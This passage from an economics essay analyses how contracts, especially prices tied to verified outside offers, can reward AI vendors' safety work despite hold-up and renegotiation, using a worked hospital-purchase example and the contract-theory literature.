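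*Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points* (Hart, 2011) suggests another advantage of general safety. In Hart's model, a seller's investment makes it more likely that the buyer will value the good highly, and that value is observable but not verifiable. A contract can encourage the investment by letting the seller choose from a range of prices afterwards. But a buyer who pays a high price resents not getting the lowest one in the range, and retaliates in small ways that no contract can prevent.

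A good outside option for the vendor reduces this resentment, because the buyer does not feel entitled to a price so low that the vendor would sell elsewhere. Suppose the contract lets the vendor charge anything from 5 to 15, and it charges 15 for the safe system. If nobody else wants the system, the hospital group feels overcharged by 10. If the clinics would pay 10, it feels overcharged by only 5. Specific safety cannot reduce resentment this way, because it does not change the vendor's outside option.

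### Investing to seem in demand

In the cases so far, both sides knew what other buyers would pay, but the vendor often knows more about this than the hospital group does. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2011), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, study a seller that privately knows what fraction of the good's value it could get elsewhere. The buyer sees how much the seller has invested, uses that to guess how good the seller's alternatives are, and makes a single offer.

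Suppose that other buyers would pay a strong vendor 80% of what the system is worth to the hospital group, and a weak vendor 40%. A strong vendor could sell the safe system elsewhere for 17.6 and the unsafe one for 8, so the safety work is worth its cost of 8 whatever the hospital group offers. A weak vendor could sell the safe system for only 8.8 and the unsafe one for 4. If the hospital group knew the vendor was weak, it would offer no more than the vendor could get elsewhere, and the vendor would skip the work. But if the hospital group does not know, a weak vendor that does the work looks like a strong one and may get an offer of 17.6.

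The hospital group then has to decide whether to make a low offer in case the vendor is bluffing. Every vendor accepts 17.6, which leaves the hospital group with 4.4. An offer of 8.8 leaves it with 13.2 if the vendor is weak and nothing if the vendor is strong. When no more than a third of vendors are weak, 17.6 is the better offer. Weak vendors can then count on getting 17.6, so they all do the safety work. If vendors could choose how much to spend, they would still spend somewhat too little, because a strong vendor considers only 80% of the value it creates and the weak ones would only copy the strong ones.

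If half of the vendors are weak, the hospital group will not offer 17.6 to every vendor that has done the safety work, because it would gain by offering 8.8 and risking a refusal. In equilibrium, a weak vendor does the work half the time, and the hospital group makes the low offer to about 64% of the vendors that have done it. Strong vendors refuse the low offer and sell elsewhere for 17.6, although the system is worth 22 to the hospital group. Compared with a case where the hospital group knew each vendor's alternatives, the parties lose an average of 1.4 per negotiation from failed deals and gain only 1 from the extra safety work by weak vendors.

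Better alternatives for every vendor can also reduce safety work. Suppose that 30% of vendors are weak, so all of them invest. If other buyers then raise their offers to 50% of the system's value for weak vendors and 90% for strong ones, the hospital group would have to pay 19.8 to be sure of a deal and would keep only 2.2. It does better to offer 11 and risk losing the deal, so some weak vendors stop investing. If the hospital group knew each vendor's alternatives, the same change would not reduce anyone's investment.

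Signalling rewards only the safety work that the buyer can see, so a vendor that wants to seem in demand has more reason to pay for a large red-team exercise with a long report than for careful training that would protect patients just as well but leave nothing to show the hospital group.

### Paying for outside offers

A vendor can also improve its bargaining position by looking for other buyers. It has to pay for demonstrations, security reviews and trial installations, none of which makes the system more valuable to the hospital group. Suppose the vendor has already built the safe system and has no other buyer. If the parties split the difference, finding a buyer that would pay 10 raises the price the hospital group pays from 11 to 16, so the vendor would spend up to 5 on the search. If the hospital group names the price, the vendor would spend up to 10. Under deal-me-out it would spend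 nothing, because an offer of 10 does not change the price.

Once the safety work is complete, money spent looking for another buyer is wasted from the two parties' point of view. But a vendor that expects to find another buyer may do safety work it would otherwise skip. Suppose the search costs 2 and the parties split the difference. Without the search, the vendor does not invest, and each party gets 5. With the search, the vendor gets 16, spends 10 on the safety work and the search, and keeps 6. The hospital group also gets 6. Both would do even better if they could agree on a price that rewarded the safety work without the search.

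Looking for better offers can also damage the seller's relationship with the buyer. In a second experiment, Morita and Servátka compared sellers who chose their own outside option with sellers whose option a computer assigned at random. The results suggested that buyers saw choosing an option as opportunistic when it was worth 65, but not when it was worth 25 or 35.

Buyers can spend money on outside offers too. The hospital group might run a costly trial with a second vendor mainly to get a discount from the first. In *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining*, De Magistris (2021) models a buyer that searches secretly before the talks. If bargaining favours the buyer, the buyer already gets the lowest possible price and does not search. If it favours the seller, the buyer gambles on a search that will find either an excellent offer or nothing useful. The seller charges the buyer's full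 value, and the two trade only when the search has failed. The buyer therefore gets no discount from searching in secret, and some worthwhile deals do not happen. If the parties could sign a contract before the search, the seller could promise a low price if the buyer agreed not to search.

A seller may even keep searching after it has agreed to a deal. This is common in company takeovers, where the target often promises to pay the first bidder a termination fee if it leaves for a better offer. LinkedIn would have owed Microsoft $725 million if it had sold itself to Salesforce instead. Che, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Optimal Selling Mechanisms With Endogenous Seller Outside Offers* that a seller maximises its revenue by keeping the right to leave and paying such a fee if it does. The seller searches less when the first buyer values the asset more.

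The arrangement that is best for the seller is still inefficient. The seller does not know exactly how much the buyer values the asset, and it leaves whenever an outside offer exceeds the buyer's "virtual value", the true value minus a deduction for that uncertainty. Suppose the vendor thinks the hospital group's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30, and the true value is 22. The virtual value is then 14, so the vendor would leave for an offer of 15, even though the system is worth 22 to the hospital group.

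## Tying the price to the seller's outside option

If the hospital group can name the price, it pays the vendor only what the clinics would pay. General safety work then raises the vendor's price by 6 but costs it 8, so the vendor loses 2 by doing it. An outside-option contract covers that loss by tying the price to what the vendor could verifiably earn elsewhere and adding a premium to that amount. The hospital group owes the premium only if outside offers reach the level that a safe system would attract.

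Tying the price to the seller's outside option avoids part of the problem of proof. A judge can't tell whether red-teamers tried hard, but can read a signed offer from a chain of clinics. If the clinics examined the system before making the offer, the amount is evidence of how good the work was.

A search found no version of this contract written for AI vendors. The closest work it found was *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), in which firms that build on an AI model bear some of the costs of poor safety. The model's provider invests in safety because it can charge those firms more for access to a safer model. The rest of the design comes from general work on contracts, much of it about wages and raw materials, which applies to AI vendors only if the same assumptions hold for them.

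### When a fixed price holds

MacLeod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, looked for incomplete contracts that would still lead the parties to invest efficiently, and found that in one case a fixed price is enough.

Suppose the contract sets a price of 15 for the safe system, which is worth 22 to the hospital group, leaving the group 7 better off. The clinics would pay the vendor 10, and a rival's system would leave the hospital group 5 better off after paying for it. Both sides do better under the contract, so neither can credibly threaten to leave, and either can insist on the contract price if the other asks for a better one. With these alternatives, neither side could force a change to any price between 10 and 17.

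If the clinics raise their offer to 16, the hospital group has to match it. The vendor has to cut its price to 13 if a better rival appears whose system would leave the hospital group 9 better off.

According to Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent in *Contract Form, Wage Flexibility and Employment*, the 1993 result is that the best contract fixes a wage, which the parties renegotiate when the worker or the firm has a better alternative in the market. Marimon and Rendahl (2016) found a similar pattern in a model where one party repeatedly chooses how much to invest. A competitive enough outside offer triggers renegotiation, and the new terms are worth exactly as much to the investing party as leaving.

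The fixed-price result depends on switching costs that neither party controls. If switching would require the hospital group to retrain its staff and the vendor to rebuild its software for the clinics, both have worse alternatives, and the price can stay the same under a wider range of conditions. MacLeod and Malcomson found that such prices change only occasionally, sometimes by small amounts.

A fixed price protects investments whose benefits go to the investor. A vendor that cuts the cost of running the system by 1 keeps the saving, and a hospital group that trains its doctors to use the system keeps the benefit. Malcomson (1997), in *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets*, concluded that where changing jobs is costly, fixed but renegotiable wages can protect general investments by both employer and employee. He found it much harder to write a contract that makes both sides invest efficiently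 in skills or equipment specific to their relationship, and suggested that one side make all of those investments where possible.

Safety work mainly benefits the buyer, so a fixed price of 15 gives the vendor no reason to do it. A lower fixed price provides some incentive. If the contract sets the price at 4, the unsafe system sells for 4. The clinics would offer 10 for the safe one, and the hospital group would have to match that offer. But the vendor still gains only 6 from making the system safe.

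According to Lemieux and colleagues, MacLeod and Malcomson's approach can achieve efficiency in many cases of cooperative investment, not only when the investment helps the investor. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* explains when outside value is enough. An agent invests in an asset that is worth more to the principal than to the agent. The principal can hold the agent up, but the investment also makes the asset more valuable to the agent, which helps the agent in renegotiation. If the second effect is stronger, a contract that gives one party an option to trade at a set price achieves the best outcome. If it is weaker, the best outcome is difficult to reach and often impossible. The hospital example has the same weakness, because better offers from the clinics recover only three-quarters of the vendor's cost.

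### When the price has to move

MacLeod and Malcomson concluded that when both sides make specific investments, the contract instead needs escalator clauses, which adjust the price automatically by an agreed formula. The adjustments must be large enough that neither side wants to renegotiate. The intuition is that renegotiation would expose both sides to hold-up again.

Hart's *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (2009) reached a similar conclusion in a model with no investment. A buyer and seller agree on a price before they know what the good will be worth, what it will cost or what each could get elsewhere. Later, either of them can refuse to cooperate unless the other accepts a new price. They will reach a new deal, but the relationship sours. They stop answering each other's calls promptly or volunteering useful information, and the deal loses a fraction of its value.

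A fight destroys value, so neither side starts one over a small amount. Both sides will tolerate a range of prices, and the width of that range equals the value that a fight would destroy. Suppose a fight would destroy 10% of the safe system's value, delivery is free and the hospital group has no alternative supplier. Hart assumes that the two sides split the difference after a fight. If the clinics would pay 10, the vendor would get 14.9 from a fight, so it tolerates any price above that. The hospital group tolerates any price below 17.1.

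If the clinics then cut their budgets and would pay only 4, the range drops to between 11.9 and 14.1. No fixed price avoids a dispute in both cases. At 15, the hospital group would start one after the budget cuts, and at 14, the vendor would start one before them. But if a court can verify a published index of what clinics spend on such systems, the contract can prevent disputes in both cases by setting a price of 16 when the index is high and 13 when it is low.

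Hart proved this more generally. If a verifiable signal carries information about the parties' circumstances, and the best fixed price depends on the signal's value, an indexed contract does strictly better than a fixed one. A signal that revealed the circumstances perfectly would prevent hold-up altogether.

Hart's evidence comes from other people's studies of coal and petroleum coke, where suppliers and buyers commonly index their prices. Those studies attribute the practice mainly to a wish to prevent opportunism, although sharing risk is another possible reason. Hart also cites David Card's research on union contracts in Canada, which always tied wages to consumer prices and never to conditions in the particular industry. Industry conditions would have been a better guide to what the workers could earn elsewhere, and Hart admits that the choice is hard to explain. AI contracts may have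 a similar problem if parties choose an index because it is familiar, even though a different one would suit them better.

A fixed price can also prevent worthwhile trade. Lemieux and colleagues compared American jobs with and without bonus pay, using survey data from 1976 to 1998 on 3,053 male heads of household. When local unemployment rose, men in fixed-wage jobs worked fewer hours, and their hourly pay hardly changed. In jobs with bonuses, pay fell but hours did not. The paper's explanation is that only the firm knows how productive the work is, so workers refuse a wage cut because the firm may be lying about hard times, and the firm lays some of them off. In their model, wages respond only to credible signals, such as an offer from another firm.

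The same reasoning suggests that a hospital group might accept a higher price based on a clinic's offer when it would not accept one based only on the vendor's word. But the index in Hart's 2009 model follows conditions that neither party controls, so it prevents disputes without giving the vendor a reason to do safety work. To give the vendor one, the price has to depend on something that the vendor's own work changes.

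### Letting the buyer choose between two prices

Hart came closer to this in his 2011 paper on investments that a contract cannot specify. One of its examples uses the same outside values as the hospital example. The better version of the good is worth 20 to the buyer and would earn the seller 10 elsewhere, while the worse version is worth 14 and would earn 4. The seller has an even chance of producing the better version if it invests, and otherwise always produces the worse one.

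Suppose the investment costs 2, and the contract lets the buyer choose between two prices, 10 and 6. The seller can leave without penalty. The buyer would prefer to pay 6, but a seller with the better good would refuse and earn 10 elsewhere, so the buyer chooses 10. A seller with the worse good accepts 6 because it could earn only 4 elsewhere. Investing therefore gives the seller an even chance of earning an extra 4, which is just enough to cover the cost.

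Under this contract, the court does not need to know the good's quality or the seller's outside offers, because the seller's threat to leave determines the price. But a seller with the worse good would refuse any price below 4, so the two prices can differ by at most 6. With an even chance of success, the contract cannot reward an investment that costs more than 3. Safety work in the hospital example always succeeds, so this kind of contract could reward an investment of up to 6, which is still less than 8.

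The contract also causes some of the resentment that Hart expects when a contract allows more than one price, because a seller who receives 6 knows the price could have been 10. If each unit of disappointment causes 0.2 units of damage, the average loss in this example is 0.4.

Hart could not work out the best contract when investment raises the seller's outside option, but he found a case in which a contract works perfectly. The outside offer for the good product must exceed the buyer's full value for the bad one by at least the cost of the investment. The seller then charges a price equal to the outside offer for the good product and the buyer's full value for the bad one. In the hospital example, the clinics would have to offer at least 18 for the safe system, because the hospital group values the unsafe one at 10 and the work costs 8. The group would not resent paying 18, since the vendor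 could get that from the clinics.

All of this assumes that the parties cannot renegotiate. Hart made that assumption partly to show that outside options matter even when contracts are most powerful.

### A price that follows outside offers

When outside offers rise by less than the cost of the safety work, the contract has to make the price rise faster than the offers do. Let s be the amount of safety work, c(s) what it costs the vendor, v(s) what the system is then worth to the hospital group, and w(s) what other buyers would pay for it. The simplest contract sets the price at

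p = a + b·w(s)

where a is a fixed sum and b is the amount by which the price rises when outside offers rise by 1. A court never has to measure s. It only has to verify w.

The vendor keeps adding safety until a little more of it costs as much as it adds to the price, which happens when b·w′(s) = c′(s). The marks denote the effect of a little more safety. The efficient amount is the one at which a little more safety costs as much as it adds to the hospital group's value, so that v′(s) = c′(s). The vendor therefore chooses the efficient amount if

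b = v′(s) / w′(s)

at that amount, provided that safety work has diminishing returns. If the last bit of safety is worth twice as much to the hospital group as to other buyers, the price should rise by 2 for each 1 that other buyers add to their offers. This derivation uses standard methods, but it is an illustration and not a result from any of the papers above.

The parties have to estimate that ratio when they sign, but they do not have to agree on what good safety work consists of or predict which methods will turn out best.

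In the hospital example, the work adds 12 to the hospital group's value and 6 to outside offers, so b is 2. If a is −4, the price is 4 for the unsafe system and 16 for the safe one. The vendor gets the full 12 that its work is worth and keeps 8 after costs. But the hospital group keeps 6 in either case, the same as without the contract, so it will want a lower a. If a is −6, the price of the safe system is 14, the hospital group keeps 8 and the vendor keeps 6. The formula then gives only 2 for the unsafe system, but this price has no effect because the vendor would sell that system to the clinics for 4.

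Whatever the formula gives, the price cannot be less than w, or the vendor will leave. It also cannot be more than w + D, where D is the most a court would make the hospital group pay for breaking the contract. If the price were higher, the group would do better to break the contract, pay D in damages and offer the vendor w.

### How much a court has to enforce

The vendor in the example faces a yes-or-no choice, so the contract can be simpler. The hospital group names the price as before, but if the vendor has a verified outside offer of 10, the group must pay 10 plus a premium.

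A premium of 2 makes the price 12. The vendor keeps 4 after paying for the safety work, the same as it would get for the unsafe system, so a premium slightly above 2 is enough for it to do the work. The hospital group then keeps nearly 10, compared with 6 if the vendor skips the work.

More generally, let c be the cost of the work, w₀ the outside value without it and w₁ the outside value with it. The vendor does the work if

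premium ≥ c − (w₁ − w₀)

and the hospital group pays the premium only if it is no more than D. The contract therefore works if D is at least c − (w₁ − w₀), which is 2 in the example. If nobody else wanted the system, the contract would have to enforce all 8. A D of 5 would be plenty in the first case and too little in the second. The clinics do three-quarters of the enforcement just by being willing to buy.

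It is realistic to assume that at least some buyers will drop a high price if they can get away with it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had AI agents act as customer and supplier. The customer held an option to buy at $15,000, but could let it lapse and name its own price. The suppliers never made the $8,000 investment.

The required premium depends on the bargaining rule. Under deal-me-out with equal shares, the vendor also gains 6 from the work, so the shortfall is again 2. If the parties split the difference, the vendor gains 9 and needs no premium. A contract drafted for a buyer that can name the price works in all three cases, though the hospital group may pay more than it has to.

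A premium can also get a vendor that would do some safety work anyway to do more. Suppose that spending s on safety makes the system worth 10 + 6√s to the hospital group and 4 + 3√s to the clinics. The efficient amount to spend is 9. If the hospital group pays only what the clinics would, the vendor spends 2.25 and keeps 6.25. If the vendor spent 9, the clinics would pay 13 and the vendor would keep 4. A premium of 2.25, due when outside offers reach 13, makes up the difference. The contract quadruples the vendor's safety spending, and a court has to enforce only the premium, which is a quarter of that spending.

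Penalties on the vendor could reduce the premium further. So far the vendor has been able to leave at no cost. If it also owed damages of 1 for leaving, the contract could set the price at 3 for the unsafe system and 11 for the safe one. The vendor would then gain 8 from doing the work, even though the premium is only 1. It would end up with 3, less than the 4 it could earn without a contract, so the hospital group would have to pay it at least 1 for signing.

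If the vendor can sell copies to everybody, it can't credibly threaten to leave, so a hospital group that can name the price offers almost nothing. The safety work still brings in 6 from the clinics and costs 8, so the contract still has to supply just over 2. The contract can use the clinics' payments as evidence, which is more reliable than using offers.

Specific safety work, such as testing against the hospital group's own drug list, leaves outside offers at 4. The required premium is then the whole 8, and because the offers don't change, the hospital group can't use them to tell whether the premium is due. Restrictive work lowers outside offers from 4 to 2 and requires a premium of 10. The formula would then set b to −6, so the hospital group would pay more as outside offers fell, and a vendor could earn the extra money by making its product worse.

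### What can go wrong with outside offers

A court has to be able to check the outside offer. A signed offer with a price, a delivery date and a description of the system may be enough, but a sales manager's account of an encouraging meeting is not. If the offer is confidential, the parties would need an auditor to read it and report the price. A verified offer would also reduce the buyer's uncertainty in Goldlücke and Schmitz' model, where only the seller knows how good its alternatives are.

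A vendor has to spend money to seek a formal offer and may still not get one. If the paperwork and demonstrations cost the vendor 1, the premium has to rise from 2 to 3. If a vendor that has done the safety work gets a formal offer only 80% of the time, the premium has to be 2.5 even when the paperwork and demonstrations are free. De Magistris makes a similar point about employers, who may interview many candidates and still not find a good one willing to work for a low wage.

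It may be easier to fake an offer than to do the safety work. Suppose the vendor skips the work and persuades a friendly clinic to offer 10 for a system worth only 4 to it. If the hospital group and the court believe the offer, the vendor collects 12 instead of 4. It gains 8, the same as it would get in revenue from doing the work, so it will fake the offer if this costs less than 8. Even without the contract, a believable fake would gain the vendor 6, because the hospital group would match the offer, and the contract's premium adds the other 2.

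One defence is to let the hospital group decline to pay and send the vendor to the clinic instead, which would have to pay 10 for something worth 4 to it. That would discourage a clinic that was only doing the vendor a casual favour, but not a clinic that the vendor had secretly promised to repay. Completed sales to several unrelated customers would be harder to fake. The contract could also exclude offers from the vendor's investors and business partners. But AI suppliers, customers and investors are often the same companies, so this might also exclude many genuine offers.

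The buyer can manipulate offers too. The hospital group usually sees the vendor's safety test results and could insist that they stay secret. If the clinics cannot see the results, they also offer 4 for the safe system, and the hospital group gets a system worth 22 for 4. A vendor that expects this will skip the safety work. Before spending anything, the vendor should therefore insist on the right to show its test results to other buyers.

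A more basic problem is that other buyers pay for many things besides safety. Suppose the vendor could spend 5 on making the system faster. The clinics would pay 10 for the faster system, up from 4, but the hospital group would value it at only 11, up from 10. The vendor would collect the full price of 12 and keep 7 after costs, compared with 4 if it did the safety work. The hospital group would pay 12 for an unsafe system worth 11 to it, leaving it worse off than with no contract.

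Outside offers also change for reasons unrelated to the vendor. If a competitor releases a cheap system, the clinics might offer 7 for the safe system and 1 for the unsafe one. A vendor that invested in safety would then miss the threshold of 10 and lose its premium. In a boom, offers might rise enough that even a vendor that did nothing would reach the threshold.

One way to deal with both problems is to compare two versions of the same model, one with the safety work and one without. The clinics' offers differ by 6 in good times and bad, and extra speed raises both offers. The hospital group could owe the premium if the difference reached 6. But the clinics would have to make serious offers for the version without the safety work, and an offer is serious only if the vendor might accept it, so the vendor would have to be willing to sell a system it knew was less safe. The comparison also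 fails for safety work that the vendor cannot separate from the rest of the model's training.

The contract is vulnerable to measurement error and manipulation when outside offers rise only slightly with safety. If the work raised them by 1 while adding 12 to the hospital group's value, b would have to be 12. An error of 1 in measuring the offers would then change the price by 12, more than the cost of the work. The vendor would also get 12 more from the hospital group for every 1 it added to an outside offer by trickery, so the contract would mainly reward persuasive selling.

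The design is therefore most promising where several expert buyers test competing systems carefully and care about the same failures. Large hospitals might do this for medical systems, and banks for fraud-detection systems. The design is least promising when only the buyer and the vendor can judge the safety work.

### Clauses that come close

Several kinds of clause in ordinary commercial contracts resemble parts of this design. Klein mentions two, most-favoured-customer clauses and links to published price indices, as ways to control long-term prices and prevent holdups. The table below shows what each clause would do for the vendor in the hospital example, where the safety work costs 8 and raises the clinics' offer from 4 to 10.

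| Clause | What moves the price | Vendor's extra revenue from the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 15 | Nothing, unless someone gets a better offer | 0 |
| Take-or-pay | Nothing, even if the buyer uses less | 0 |
| Published index | Prices across the industry | Almost 0 |
| Matching a rival vendor's price | The rival's price | 0 |
| Cost-plus | The vendor's recorded spending | At least 8 |
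| Most-favoured-customer | The vendor's lowest price to anyone else | Up to 6 |
| Buyer's right to match | The best offer from another buyer | 6 |
| Outside-option contract with a premium of 2 | A verified outside offer | 8 |

A most-favoured-customer clause promises the buyer the lowest price that the vendor gives anyone. If the clinics are the only other customers, the most the hospital group can pay is the clinics' price, which rises from 4 to 10 when the vendor does the safety work. But the customer who pays least may care least about safety. If a data-entry firm buys the same model for 4 and would pay no more for a safer one, the hospital group also pays 4, and the vendor earns nothing extra from the group for the safety work. The clause also makes discounts expensive, because a vendor that charges a small charity 1 less has to charge the hospital group 1 less too.

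With a right to match, the buyer can keep the vendor by paying whatever another buyer has offered. The hospital group then pays the same as if it could set the price itself. The clause may even reduce outside offers. Clinics that expect the hospital group to match any reasonable bid have little reason to spend money evaluating the system, because they would win it only when the hospital group, which knows the system better, thought the price too high.

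A clause that makes the vendor match a rival's price ties the price to the buyer's outside option instead of the seller's. If the clause treats tested and untested systems as comparable and a rival sells an untested one for 6, the vendor has to sell its tested system for 6. To avoid punishing safety work, the clause must compare only systems that have passed the same tests, so the parties have to define those tests in a way that a court can apply.

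Unlike an outside offer, a published index such as the average price of medical AI systems is not easily manipulated by one vendor, but it also barely responds to that vendor's safety work. The contract can therefore reward safety work with a separate premium and use an index to keep the rest of the price in line with the market, so that neither side reopens the contract. Hart mentions another option from practice, letting the parties renegotiate if an index passes some limit. Because the contract provides for renegotiation, neither side need see it as hostile.

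Take-or-pay contracts oblige the buyer to pay for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, they arise when only one side makes specific investments. Such a contract would stop the hospital group from threatening to leave after the vendor had built something for it. But as with a fixed price, the buyer would pay the same for a careless system as for a careful one.

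Under cost-plus pricing, the vendor gets its 8 back, usually with a profit on top. This works if the vendor can invoice for the safety work and the buyer cares only that someone did it. But the vendor gets the same 8 for a lazy red-team exercise as for a thorough one, and may prefer whichever method costs the most. Klein's warning about such formulas, in his account of Fisher Body, is that parties negotiate partly to prevent holdups and partly to get terms they can later exploit.

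These clauses can also interfere with one another. Suppose the hospital group agrees to pay a premium over the clinics' price, and the clinics are contractually entitled to match the lowest price any hospital pays. Each price then depends on the other, so neither reflects a buyer's own estimate of what the safety work is worth. An outside-option contract needs at least one outside buyer that bases its offer on its own judgement of the system.

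## Renegotiation after the seller has invested

In the hospital example, an outside-option contract rewards safety work with a premium of just over 2. The vendor can count on that money only if the hospital group still has to pay it once the work is done. But the two sides can renegotiate, meaning replace their contract, whenever both agree. This is useful when circumstances change, but it also lets the hospital group wait until the vendor has spent its 8, refuse to buy on the agreed terms, and offer worse ones. How much harm this does depends on who benefits from the investment.

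### Contracts that protect cost-cutting

A fixed price protects a vendor that invests in cutting its own costs, but the right contract is less obvious when nobody knows how much the buyer will need. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) showed that a simple contract for a fixed quantity can still protect the vendor's investment, even though the parties will probably renegotiate the quantity.

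Suppose the vendor can pay for engineering that lowers the cost of serving each hospital by 1. The contract is for 10 hospitals, but the group will need the system in either 5 or 15, with equal probability. If it needs 15, the vendor keeps the whole saving on the first 10 but has to bargain with the group over the other 5. If they split the gains evenly, the vendor keeps only half the saving on those 5, so it gets 12.5 of a total saving of 15. Edlin and Reichelstein call the shortfall of 2.5 a holdup tax.

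If the group needs only 5, it has to pay the vendor to release it from the rest of the contract. The engineering makes serving all 10 more profitable for the vendor, so the group has to pay more for the release. The vendor gains 7.5, although the engineering saves only 5 in the hospitals it serves. Edlin and Reichelstein call the extra 2.5 a breach subsidy. On average the vendor gains 10, the same as the engineering's average saving, so it has the right incentive to invest.

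In this example the vendor can ask a court to order specific performance. Expectation damages instead leave the victim of a breach as well off as if the other side had kept the contract. Edlin and Reichelstein found that these damages can also give one party the right incentive, but generally not both at once. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option contracts and renegotiation*, proposed option contracts, which let one side decide whether to trade on agreed terms. These too can protect an investment that benefits the investor.

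All of these contracts rely on the vendor gaining more from carrying them out once it has invested, but investing in safety does not increase that gain.

### Why safety work is harder to protect

In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, Hausch and Che (1999) concluded that if the parties to such cooperative investments cannot commit not to renegotiate, they can do no better than to sign no contract and bargain after the investment is made.

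The more a contract settles in advance, the less the vendor gains from safety work, as the hospital example shows. With no contract, no other buyers and an even split, the work raises the vendor's revenue by 6. Suppose the two sides instead sign a contract to install the system in half of the group's hospitals at a fixed price. That price is the same for a safe system and an unsafe one, so the work raises only what the vendor can get for the other half, by 3. If the contract covers every hospital, the work adds nothing to the vendor's revenue.

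An option works better only if the hospital group cannot let it lapse and then bargain. Suppose the group must either buy at 15 or not buy at all. It would buy the safe system, worth 22, and turn down the unsafe one, worth 10, so the vendor would do the safety work and keep 7. But if the group can bargain after the option lapses, it gets half of 22, which is 11, instead of the 7 it would get by paying 15. The vendor's gain from making the system safe is then 6 again.

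The parties could also ask both sides to report to a court whether the system is safe. Let S be what the vendor gets if both reports are "safe" and U what it gets if both are "unsafe". The vendor does the work if S exceeds U by at least 8. When the reports conflict, the court cannot tell which side is lying, so it has to order the same terms whichever side it is. Suppose it orders the hospital group to pay p and the vendor to supply a fraction q of the hospitals. Leaving the other hospitals without the system wastes value, so the parties renegotiate and split what they recover.

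The hospital group must not gain by calling a safe system unsafe, which requires

S ≤ p + ½(1 − q) × 22

and the vendor must not gain by calling an unsafe system safe, which requires

U ≥ p + ½(1 − q) × 10

Subtracting one from the other gives

S − U ≤ 6(1 − q)

So however the contract uses the reports, the vendor gains at most 6 from the work, the same as with no contract. This argument is simplified and uses the hospital example's numbers, but the obstacle is general. The court can keep both sides honest only if it can impose an outcome that hurts them both, and they will always agree to undo that outcome.

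Reports would work if the parties could not undo a cancellation. The contract could pay 15 for a safe system and 5 for an unsafe one, and cancel the deal for good if the reports conflicted, so either side would lose the deal by lying. According to Göller, in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*, Joel Watson showed in 2007 that the timing of renegotiation also matters. Contracts can achieve most when the parties cannot renegotiate, less when they can renegotiate before they report, and least when they can renegotiate afterwards.

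Hausch and Che's result needs several other assumptions. The vendor must get only a small part of the direct benefit of its work. Both sides must be able to see how good the work was, but the court must be unable to see the work or anything that depends on it. The parties must divide in fixed shares whatever they bargain over. And the court must in effect carry out the trade itself, so that it doesn't matter which side moves last.

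Other buyers often value general safety work, and when they do, the option contract in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, by Aaron Edlin and Benjamin Hermalin, can succeed. But the work must raise those buyers' offers by more than it raises the clinics' offers in the hospital example.

An AI buyer also probably cannot see everything the vendor did. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, found that contracts are generally valuable in Hausch and Che's setting if one side knows more than the other and closing the gap is costly. He studied farm supply chains, but the same conditions apply to a hospital group buying from an AI developer. His result offers limited comfort, though, because a buyer that cannot see the work also has to worry that the vendor never did it.

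### When the last chance to trade comes

The hospital group can escape its option only by letting it lapse and buying anyway. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) responded to a different pessimistic result, about deals in which nobody can predict which product the buyer will need. They objected that earlier work had implicitly assumed that one side could extort money by threatening to do something that would hurt both. They showed that without this assumption, a simple buyer's option works in those deals too.

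The same objection changes the hospital example. Suppose the group holds an option to buy at 15, and the option stays open while the parties talk. The group threatens to walk away from the safe system unless the vendor accepts 11. But if the talks fail, the group will still want to use its option, because paying 15 for a system worth 22 is better than having no system. So the vendor can refuse to cut the price. It gets 15 for the safe system but only 5 for the unsafe one, which the group would never buy at 15. The difference of 10 exceeds the cost of the safety work.

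This depends on the option lasting longer than the talks. Edlin and Hermalin objected that if the option expires on 31 March and the system is still useful on 1 April, the group can wait a day and bargain from scratch. The vendor needs a price of at least 13 to cover the cost of the work and match the 5 it could get for an unsafe system. At that price, the group gets 9 by using its option and 11 by waiting, so it will wait unless the delay destroys more than about 18% of the system's value. A delay might destroy that much for a system built to handle one winter's flu season, but rarely for an ordinary software licence.

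Buzard and Watson (2010), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, assume that the parties have only one chance to trade and that all bargaining takes place before it. They then consider who carries out the trade. In most earlier models, including Hausch and Che's, the court in effect does. In practice a person has to deliver or install the good, and a contract can make payment depend on what that person chooses.

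Buzard and Watson show that a contract can produce efficient investment when one side invests and the other completes the trade, even if all the direct benefit goes to the side that did not invest. Suppose the vendor does the safety work and the hospital group installs the system. The contract lets the vendor name a price, and the group then either installs the system and pays or does neither. The vendor can ask for almost 22 if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the vendor asks for almost 10, because at a price near 22 the group would refuse to install it and the vendor would get only 5 in renegotiation. The vendor therefore gains the full 12 from the work. It can share the benefit by paying the group 7 for signing, which leaves each side with about 7.

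When the investor also controls the trade, a contract usually can't achieve efficient investment. In Buzard and Watson's numerical example, the investor chooses a level between 1 and 3. Each extra unit costs it 3.5 and adds 4 to the joint value, so 3 is efficient. With no contract, the investor keeps only half of the added value, which is less than its cost, so it stays at 1. Buzard and Watson find an option contract that raises the level to 1.5 when the investor controls the trade, but the level rises to 3 when the other side controls it.

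The modest improvement to 1.5 comes from offering the investor an alternative it would want only if it had invested little. Taking that alternative leaves less to bargain over, which makes low investment less profitable. An AI contract can make little use of this, because a safe system costs the vendor about as much to deliver as an unsafe one.

The contract's wording partly determines whether an AI vendor completes the trade itself. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers seems to control delivery, but the contract could count the sale as complete only when the hospital group activates the service. Limiting the two sides to a single chance to trade is much harder, because a group that declines to install the system on Monday can call the vendor on Tuesday, and both would then want a deal.

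At the opposite extreme, Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, lets the parties renegotiate without a deadline, though delay hurts both. Under his contract, one side may set the terms after the investment, and the other has an option to accept them that never expires. Sometimes one side also has to post a bond.

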